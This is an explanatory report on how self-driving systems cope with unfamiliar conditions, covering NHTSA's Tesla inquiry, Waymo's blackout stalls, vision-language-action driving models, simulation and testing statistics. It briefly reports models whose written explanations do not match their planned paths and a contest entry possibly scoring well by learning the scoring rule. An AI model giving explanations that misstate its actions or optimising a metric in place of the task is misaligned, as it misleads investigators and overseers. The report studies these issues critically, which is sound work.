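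NHTSA demanded the missing figures from Tesla on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of its 24 requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The agency asked for the system's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and which kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise.

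NHTSA also asked Tesla why it turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requested any tests of how the change affected safety. Tesla may have made the change because drivers found frequent alarms annoying. A quieter alert makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but drivers who aren't looking at the screen, and so need the alert most, will miss it.

NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone. Drivers who believe public claims such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" have less reason to watch the road in a snowstorm, and NHTSA asked Tesla whether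 such claims are accurate.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and unnecessary braking, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla still had to provide counts of alarms and misses by 12 August.

### Why stopping is not always safe

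A driverless car that detects a problem has no driver to warn, so it has to respond itself. Slowing down is usually the best first step, because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. Asking a remote worker helps when the car can't interpret something it sees, such as an officer's gesture. It helps less in fog, because the worker relies on the same obscured camera images.

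Stopping protects a car from whatever lies ahead but exposes it to traffic from behind. Suppose a driverless car stops in a freeway lane in fog, and the driver behind is doing 65 miles an hour and can see only 100 metres. With the same two-second reaction time and a dry road, that driver would hit the stopped car at about 37 miles an hour. The driverless car would do better to continue slowly to the shoulder or the next exit, if it can still see well enough to get there. It therefore has to react while it can still drive, which is another reason to set the first threshold low.

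On city streets, a stopped car is less likely to cause a serious crash, but it can block other people, as several Waymo cars did on San Francisco's flooded streets. The problem gets much worse when many cars stop at once.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's software was already correctly programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out, the requests piled up and cars sat waiting for answers.

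Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Waymo disclosed these figures to state regulators, and they appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). That is about one long stop for every four dark signals crossed, although some of the stops probably had other causes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. (SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.)

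Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. A Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue held up a fire crew on its way to a fire. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

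Remote assistance can work well on an ordinary day and fail quickly in an emergency. Suppose 20 remote workers cover a city and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars generally get an answer soon. At 50, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

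The same is true of false alarms. With the threshold of 2 in the earlier example, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would raise about 91,000 false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the week, each of the roughly 70 remote workers Waymo had on duty in February 2026 would get one every eight minutes, which they could probably handle. But they won't be, because a blackout or storm affects every car in the area at once. Some of those 70 people also have other work in an emergency, because the figure includes a team that responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

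Waiting cars can also create more work by causing congestion, which gives other cars more confusing scenes to request help with. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

The cars could mostly handle a dark signal, and Koopman told Fortune (2025) that their software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". But software also controls how readily a car requests help, and a cautious setting that was sensible for a few dozen cars had become a hazard for several hundred. Waymo says that it chose the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and had to adjust them to suit a larger fleet.

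Waymo had some warning of this. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency centre, and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The agency said Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain said the company can now alert its whole fleet to a blackout, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, this raises the threshold for requesting help when the company already knows the reason for the alarms. It should prevent the same queue of requests from building up again, but it also makes a car less likely to request help at a dark junction where it needs it, such as one where an officer is directing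 traffic by hand.

The remedy also depends on somebody identifying the emergency and the cars receiving the message. An earthquake could cut off mobile networks along with the power, leaving cars unable to ask for help or receive instructions. San Francisco wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and rehearse those plans with the city. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March 2026 but declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

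## Do reasoning models, simulated scenes and live road data close the gap?

A car that stops in front of an unfamiliar scene still hasn't dealt with it. Developers are trying to improve on this by giving cars general knowledge about the world, training them on generated scenes, and telling them about closures and storms in advance. General knowledge and generated scenes have improved results in laboratory tests, but little public evidence shows how much they help on real roads. Advance warnings can lower the risk, mostly by keeping cars away from scenes they can't handle.

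### From a picture to a path

A vision-language model learns from huge collections of pictures and text, so it may have learned what a burning truck is without any driving data. A driving version, called a vision-language-action model, also generates a path for the car. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one that Waymo's researchers built from Google's Gemini. The model treats driving as a series of questions about camera images and writes every answer in plain text, including the positions of other vehicles and the coordinates of its own path.

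NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that generates a reason before it generates a path. The model cuts each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the language model processes like a word. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model uses these tokens and the car's recent motion to generate a short reason, such as that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then refines random noise, in five steps, into an acceleration and a steering curvature for every tenth of a second over about the next six seconds. Equations of motion turn those numbers into a path.

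To train the model, NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video clips with driving decisions from a fixed list and the causes of each decision. The labels could include only causes visible before the decision, because labels based on later events would train the model to cite things it couldn't yet detect.

The reasons helped most in difficult scenes, where the model's average error over six seconds was 0.868 metres, against 0.994 for a model trained on the same clips without reasons. But this error is calculated from whichever of six proposed paths came closest to the human driver's, and a real car has to choose one without knowing what the human would do. Distance from a human's path is also a crude measure when several responses would be fine. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, therefore asked experts to score alternative paths through rare scenes from Waymo's driving logs. A reasoning model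 called Poutine won the 2025 contest based on those scenes, according to *Alpamayo-R1*.

NVIDIA also tested its model in 75 difficult simulated scenes. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of them instead of 17%, but the average distance between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 kilometres). A test car then drove through city streets without human intervention, but NVIDIA doesn't say how far, so the test shows only that the model can run in a real car.

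On a workstation graphics card, generating a reason of about 40 tokens added 70 milliseconds to each decision, raising the total from 29 to 99 milliseconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 3 metres in 99 milliseconds, which is tolerable. At the same rate, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds, or 20 metres of travel. Generating the path as tokens too would have added more than 200 milliseconds.

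Larger models are harder to run on a car's computer. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company intends its Alpamayo models to serve as teachers for smaller models that run in the car. Waymo also trains small models to copy its large ones. A small model may copy its teacher well in common scenes but lose some of the general knowledge that made the teacher useful in rare scenes.

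### When the explanation and the path disagree

A model can generate a correct explanation of a hazard and still drive into it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts computer-generated pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the self-driving car's path. It then compares each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original, so any difference comes from the inserted object.

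The six models tested reacted weakly. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 when a pedestrian was standing two seconds ahead, and 62% of its plans still ended in a collision. The test cars were travelling at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 22 metres in two seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 8 metres.

In most of the pedestrian scenes, Alpamayo's text mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the braking in its planned path was usually too weak. The model misread the scene more often when the hazard was a stationary car. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only a third of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in a quarter.

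Theodoridis and colleagues judged each plan once, but a real car replans many times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer to an object. The inserted objects also weren't fully photorealistic, although a standard object detector found 99.3% of them.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the same gap in Alpamayo 1.5 and partly closed it without retraining the model, by adding a safety constraint while the second network was generating the path. The share of plans that entered the hazard's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and when the car could replan as it went, there were no collisions. The model could evidently produce a safe path but wasn't using what it had detected. The correction made braking depend on the distance to the obstacle, so it may do little for a closed lane with nothing in it.

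A model's explanation can also fail to match its steering. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected scenes in which a model's text called for a move to the left or right, then checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's text and path agreed in 71 of 155 scenes, which is close to chance. In one mismatch, the text called for the car to move right around construction barricades. Another model, AutoVLA, produced matching text and paths in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset.

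Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. The model's text can describe a small shift within the lane, but a car that shifts slightly right on a road that bends left still ends up further left than it started.

Agreement between the stated reason and the path doesn't prove that the reason produced the path, either. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote AutoVLA's reason to call for a different manoeuvre, the path changed less than when they deleted the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. If a car enters a closed lane while its text correctly describes the cones, an investigator who trusts the text may look for the fault in the wrong place.

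Training can improve the agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions, but only if developers aim for it. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for better explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85.

### Does the general knowledge survive?

Training a vision-language model to drive can erode the general knowledge that developers wanted from it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, while a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing matters only if they step out. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, though most had only two possible answers. Driving models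 scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general models they were built from. How well a model answered had no clear relationship to how well it changed its path.

Driving systems without a language model can also handle rare scenes, and may handle them better. *BLUE* (2026) reports results from Fail2Drive, a simulated test with animals on the road and fully blocked streets. The BLUE system, which uses a language model, succeeded in 59% of the unfamiliar cases, up from 55% for the model it was based on. TFv6, which uses lidar but no language model, succeeded in 71%.

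It may be safer for the language model to advise while a rule-based planner drives, as in the best performer in the interPlan test. The planner can then keep a safe distance and brake properly even if the language model's text leaves something out. But if the language model chooses the wrong lane, the planner may still follow that choice.

Waymo uses its vision-language model for "hints", such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash scene, but considers such models too slow for real-time control. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or make things up. Waymo's cars had this kind of help available in 2026 and still entered closed lanes. Without data on when the hints were right and whether the cars used them, we can't tell whether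 they prevented many more entries or made little difference.

### Practising on generated scenes

A world model is a network that predicts what a car's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and how the car moves. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Genie 3. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very wide variety of videos, so Waymo's model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

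Engineers can use Waymo's simulation model to change the weather with a written prompt, rearrange the road and its traffic, or make the car take a different route. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it and a tropical street covered in snow. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Older simulators that rebuild a recorded scene tend to break down when the car strays far from the original route, because they have no data on what was there.

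General video lacks the controls and exact geometry that a driving simulator needs. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a smaller world model that gains these through further training. It also identifies a remaining problem: the model trains on recorded history, but in a long simulation it has to continue from its own output. Small errors can therefore build up, much as they do when a car imitates human drivers.

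This process doesn't guarantee that generated water behaves like real water. Videos show what a flood looks like, but seldom how deep it is or how hard it would push a car. Ordinary videos also contain no laser reflections, so the model presumably has to learn from Waymo's own recordings how lidar responds to floodwater, and floods are rare in those recordings. Similarly, if generated road workers always step back when a car approaches, a car that trains with them could learn that it doesn't need to slow down.

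A realistic image of a winter road can hide a serious error in the simulation. Suppose a simulator generates a convincing icy street but calculates braking as if the road were dry. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour starts to react 20 metres from a stopped truck and passes the test, because 20 metres is just enough on dry asphalt. On real ice, it would hit the truck at about 28 miles an hour, based on the grip values in the earlier table.

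A simulator with inaccurate physics can still expose some kinds of failure. In San Antonio, the software detected the floodwater, but the car kept going. A simulated flood could have exposed that decision even with unrealistic currents, provided the software recognised the water. But a simulator that gets lidar reflections wrong can't reliably show whether the sensors would have detected the water.

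### Do the lessons transfer to real roads?

*Drive&Gen* (2025) reports that researchers have usually judged generated data by whether training on it improves a driving model's scores, rather than by measuring its realism directly. Waymo's announcement of its world model gives no figures for physical accuracy or improvement on real roads. Earlier weather results are a reason for caution, since training on simulated fog improved detection in real fog by only a few points.

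Theodoridis and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of transfer. They took ReCogDrive, one of the models that had barely reacted to inserted objects, and trained it briefly on edited scenes in which the right response was to brake. For each scene, they calculated the deceleration *a* as

*a* = min(*v*² / 2*s*, 8)

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, *s* is the distance in metres to a point just before the object, and 8 metres per second squared is roughly the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. For a car at 30 kilometres an hour with 9 metres to stop in, *a* is about 3.9. They also included scenes with the same objects safely off to one side, so that the model couldn't learn to brake at any sign of editing.

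They then tested the model on real, unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the input for the car's own speed. The model's share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. It also got better at braking for animals, which were not in its training scenes, and its score in ordinary driving hardly changed. However, nearly half the plans were still unsafe, and the test used single images rather than driving on a road. The training also assumed dry asphalt. Packed snow allows a deceleration of only about 2.5 m/s², so the car in the example would need 14 metres to stop instead of 9.

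Further ordinary training had made ReCogDrive worse at this task. Over three stages of its original training, its standard driving score rose from 84.1 to 90.8. But at low speeds, the safety gain from seeing an inserted car fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3.

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that rare scenes may be endlessly varied but call for a fairly small number of responses, such as braking hard, which developers can teach directly. The results with animals support this for solid obstacles. The conclusion is less convincing for closed lanes and hand signals, where the car can usually carry out the right response but has difficulty identifying it.

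Real examples remain scarce, so it is hard to confirm that any of these approaches work. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026), a study of construction zones and crash sites, had 26 real encounters for its final test. If a model handled 20 of them correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 89%.

### Telling the car about closures

A car that receives live data on lane closures doesn't have to rely on its sensors alone. US road agencies publish data on their roadworks in a standard format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. U.S. DOT, the federal transportation department, wants the data to reach both human drivers and automated driving systems. There were 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois have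 already published feeds in a newer format, the Connected Work Zones standard.

A live road data feed changes the car's starting assumption about whether a lane is closed. In the earlier example of cones on a freeway, suppose a feed lists 90% of closures, but half the lanes it lists as closed are open because work finished early or hasn't begun. The table shows the probability that a lane is closed as the car detects more cones.

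| Cones detected | No feed | Lane listed as closed | Lane not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 29% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.99% | 44% |

If the feed lists a closure, seeing one cone is nearly enough for the car to conclude that the lane is closed. But if the closure is missing from the feed, a car that relies on the feed needs to see more cones than it would with no feed. After three, it still treats the lane as more likely open than closed. The more reliable the feed usually is, the more a missing closure can mislead the car. Developers can limit this by letting a listing raise the car's estimate that a lane is closed without letting a missing listing lower it, though this causes some extra false alarms.

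Live road data is likely to have gaps because much of it starts as plans that people type in. Colorado's feed relies mostly on planned events recorded by staff at its traffic centre, according to ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025). But crews can start late, overrun or move along the road. Colorado corrects for this by adding data from internet-connected arrow boards, the flashing signs that direct traffic out of a closed lane. The boards supply a more accurate location and keep an event open while work continues. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) also finds that such devices make feeds more accurate.

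Even a perfect list of planned roadworks would leave out a police traffic break or a crash that closed a lane two minutes ago. The Volpe Center was preparing new formats for incidents and weather and expected to publish them in autumn 2026. It also checks existing feeds for errors, but it doesn't report how accurate they are or how long an update takes to appear. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than a mile in a minute, so the first cars to reach a closure may get no warning from a feed that is five minutes late.

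California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), proposes using standard data feeds to reduce work-zone intrusions by human drivers and automated vehicles. The closures that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix in April were planned, so a good feed might have helped. Waymo's June remedy included identifying planned works in advance, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

### Staying away from trouble

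A company can also narrow the operational design domain, for example by keeping its cars off freeways or parking them before a storm. The effect is easiest to describe with a simple product:

expected failures = miles driven × hazards met per mile × chance of failing at each hazard

Restricting where and when the cars drive reduces the first two terms but does not change the last. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 freeway closures a month and enters 1% of them, or ten. If the company routes its cars around 90% of the closures, the fleet will average one entry a month. The cars are still just as likely to enter any closure they meet, and the company now has only 100 encounters a month to learn from instead of 1,000.

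Restricting a service quickly after a failure makes sense because it protects people while engineers work on the software. But it can't help when a storm arrives without warning, as in Atlanta. Waymo says it will set clear guidelines for when its cars operate in winter weather, but it gives no thresholds for snowfall or ice.

Restrictions can remove some risks but shift others elsewhere. A taxi that can't use the freeway may take a longer route through city streets, with more junctions and pedestrians, and a passenger whose ride is cancelled in a storm may drive instead. Restrictions also make the safety record harder to interpret. Waymo has kept its driverless cars off freeways since November, so a month without one entering a closed freeway lane is not evidence that the software has improved.

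## How should robustness to unfamiliar conditions be tested?

Waymo must show California's DMV that its cars can handle construction zones before they can use the state's freeways without a driver again. Meanwhile, it is testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News. If those cars passed every closed lane without a mistake, the strength of that evidence would depend on the number and variety of closures they encountered.

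### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of failing in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*Fn*) when *F* is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record rules out any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

exp(−*Fn*) = 0.05

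The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *Fn* is about 3, and the highest rate that fits the record is

*F* ≈ 3 / *n*

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

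Waymo's fleet is now large enough to change part of that conclusion. The table shows the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated and how long Waymo would take to drive them at its February 2026 pace of four million miles a week.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million (16 months) | 3.9 million (1 week) |
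| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (42 years) | 125 million (7 months) |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion (over 50 years) | 161 million (9 months) |

Waymo now has enough data to report a fairly precise injury rate. A precise death rate is still decades away, although a very large difference from human drivers' rate would be detectable sooner.

Snow is much harder to test because Waymo has driven so few miles in it. If its snow driving up to October 2025 is rounded to 50,000 miles, even a record with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once per 300,000 miles in all weather, so Waymo would need about 900,000 miles in snow without such a crash to show that its cars do at least as well. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the 50,000 miles would then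 rule out only rates above about one in 10,500 miles.

To test how a car handles closed lanes, testers should count closures rather than miles. A car that handles 300 closures without a mistake probably fails at fewer than 1% of closures overall, provided the 300 are independent. Driving 300 cars with the same software past the same row of cones is closer to one test than to 300.

### What an update does to the record

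Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini put it in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, however, regularly changes both its software and the places where its cars drive.

After a software update, the miles driven on the old version should count only in part. Most of the software stays the same, but Waymo's school-bus fault showed that counting every earlier mile would be too generous. Suppose an old version has driven 300 million miles without a certain kind of failure, which rules out rates above one in 100 million miles. Engineers then release an update that they think has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that appears once per 100,000 miles. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 1/100,000, or one failure in two million miles, to the expected failure rate.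 The added amount is 50 times the highest rate that the old record allowed.

A large fleet can resolve this kind of doubt quickly. Waymo's cars drive 300,000 miles in about half a day, which gives a 95% chance of finding the fault if it exists. But the fault would then appear on public roads, with passengers in the cars. If it affects only driving in snow, the 300,000 miles would have to be driven in snow, which is six times the snow mileage assumed above.

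A company therefore needs tests that it can repeat for every release before the software reaches the road.

### Do ordinary scores predict scores under a shift?

The easiest test is to damage ordinary images with artificial noise, blur or weather. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image-recognition models in 213 conditions to see whether robustness to such damage carries over to natural changes. The models had learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. To test natural changes, the team used video frames and unaltered photographs that other researchers had gathered in different ways.

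A more accurate model usually does better on every set of photographs, so a high score on unfamiliar ones doesn't show that it is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, and β(acc₁) is the unfamiliar-photograph accuracy one would expect from a standard model with the same acc₁. Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on unfamiliar ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models as accurate as A usually get 70% on the unfamiliar photographs, and those as accurate as B get 78%, then A is 5 points better than expected and B is 2 points worse. B is still the better model to use, since it is more accurate on both sets.

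Robustness to artificial image damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes, and most techniques designed to improve robustness had little effect on how models handled natural changes. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped most, but some of the best models still gained only one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected.

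This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that detectors that do well in artificial weather also do well in real weather. But those detectors may have been better overall, and artificial fog is more like real fog than like an unusual photograph. A good score in simulated fog is therefore unlikely to show how well a detector handles a strange arrangement of cones.

A model's accuracy on familiar data is often a surprisingly good predictor of its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other. After they stretched both axes to spread out scores near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.99 for small photographs with simulated fog and 0.98 for satellite images from later years.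 For wildlife cameras in new locations, it was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.54 for models that were not.

Training on more data of the same kind made models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but did not change the relationship between the two accuracies. If driving works the same way, more miles in Phoenix would improve a car's performance in both Phoenix and Denver but leave much of the gap between them. It is far from certain that driving does work this way, because all of these models analysed single images and none of them drove.

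The pattern also has dangerous exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of their training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one, so nobody could have identified the bad models from their scores on familiar hospitals.

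Models with better ordinary accuracy can even do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen when training data contain errors and many irrelevant features. Shortcuts can have the same effect. A network that treats anything yellow as a road sign may be slightly more accurate on dry streets but much less accurate around road workers. A company can't know in advance whether better ordinary accuracy will carry over to a new condition, so it has to test in that condition.

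### Holding out whole cities and seasons

Testers can fairly simulate an unfamiliar condition by keeping all data from one city, season or type of layout out of training. The satellite test in Miller and colleagues' study did roughly this by training models on images from 2002 to 2013 and having them classify images from 2016 to 2018. Each model was scored on its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. A driving test could similarly report a system's performance in its worst city or season, since a good average can hide poor results in one of them.

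Picking test images at random, the usual way of dividing data, doesn't test robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a company has 200 images of each of 1,000 work zones and sets aside a random tenth of the images for testing. Almost every test image will come from a work zone that also appears in the training data, often in a frame recorded a fraction of a second earlier. Setting aside 100 whole work zones would give a more accurate measure of how the system handles work zones it hasn't seen.

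The number of held-out groups limits what such a test can show, however many images each contains. If a system passes in nine of ten new cities, the share of similar cities where it would pass could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A test in one new city provides very little evidence about others. Once engineers have used the failures in a held-out city to correct the software, that city is part of the development data, so the next release needs to be tested in a new one.

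Most clips in Waymo's public dataset of rare scenes come from three cities. Xu and colleagues put clips from several other cities only in the test set.

### Collecting rare events

The dataset contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of scenes such as people in uniform directing traffic, closures that force detours, and flooded roads. To measure how rare these scenes are, Xu and colleagues ran their selection method on 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the driving.

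The dataset could contain too few of the events that Waymo's cars misread, because many of its selection rules rely on labels that Waymo's own software produces when it detects and tracks objects. If the software never detects a closure, the rules may not pick out the scene. Manual selection and a separate search with Gemini probably recover some of these events.

To score a model, Xu and colleagues compare its planned path with three paths that experts have rated from 0 to 10. Experts deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They make further deductions if a path has several faults. A model's path earns the full rating of an expert-rated path if it stays close enough to it. At normal city speeds, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The score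 drops quickly beyond those limits, and a path that exceeds one of them by 20% loses 37% of its score. But no scene scores below 4, even if the model turns right where every expert-rated path turns left.

Among the six systems with a published report, average scores ranged from 7.54 for Swin-Trajectory to 7.99 for Poutine. These averages are hard to interpret as safety results, because a model could average 8 by earning 8 in every scene, or by earning 10 in two-thirds of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest. The second model would be far more dangerous, so the share of scenes with a very low score would measure safety better than the average. Poutine was also trained with the contest's scoring rule as its reward, so part of its lead may come from learning the rule.

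The test is open-loop, meaning a model's path has no effect on what happens next. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic sensor simulation would have cost too much. A model can therefore score well on the first five seconds of a closure without having to find its way out.

A newer collection, *nuReasoning* (2026), has 20,000 clips, many of them from work zones. A language model rated the difficulty of each candidate clip, and experts then accepted 82% of those rated 5 or higher. Only 0.4% of the final clips, or about 80, are rated 9 or 10, so even a large collection of rare events contains few of the most extreme ones.

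Neither collection can give a failure rate for real roads, because both consist of clips selected for difficulty. If a system fails in 10% of the clips, a tester still needs to know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

### Making danger common in simulation

Testers can use simulation to estimate a real-world failure rate through importance sampling. They make dangerous events more common in the simulation than on the road, then correct the results for the added frequency.

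Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000. The self-driving car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulated 1,000 ordinary trips would almost certainly see no crashes. If the tester instead made the other driver cut in on half the trips, about 50 of the 1,000 would end in a crash.

The raw crash rate of 5% is now far too high. To correct it, the tester gives each crash a weight *W*, which is the probability of those events on real roads, *P*, divided by their probability in the simulator, *q*:

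*W* = *P* / *q* = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The 50 crashes then count as 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash per 100,000 trips. A tester who didn't alter the traffic would need about five million trips to collect 50 crashes.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car being tested. The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at chosen moments one of them does something dangerous. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was a real possibility, discarding more than 99% of the simulated driving.

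On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.3% of runs, about 20,000 times its rate in normal traffic. After the runs were weighted, the estimated crash rate matched the normal one within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs with this method, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with the more than 20 million runs that each track would have required in normal traffic.

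That is an enormous saving, but it depends on knowing how often events happen on real roads. If drivers actually cut in on one trip in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. Feng and colleagues had large amounts of traffic data and varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. Nobody has published comparable data on how often road crews leave a gap between cones wide enough for a car. Feng and colleagues say the method could include weather, but someone would first have to collect the data.

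The simulator also has to produce every important kind of crash often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failure to do this "under-coverage". Suppose that in the earlier example, fallen cargo also causes a crash on one real trip in 100,000, but on only one simulated trip in a million. Most sets of 1,000 runs will contain no fallen-cargo crash, and the tester will report half the true crash rate. Occasionally a set will contain one, with a weight of 10, and the estimate will be about 500 times too high. If the simulator can't produce a hazard at all, weighting can't add it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event simulations commonly use simplified traffic models, which can make them less realistic.

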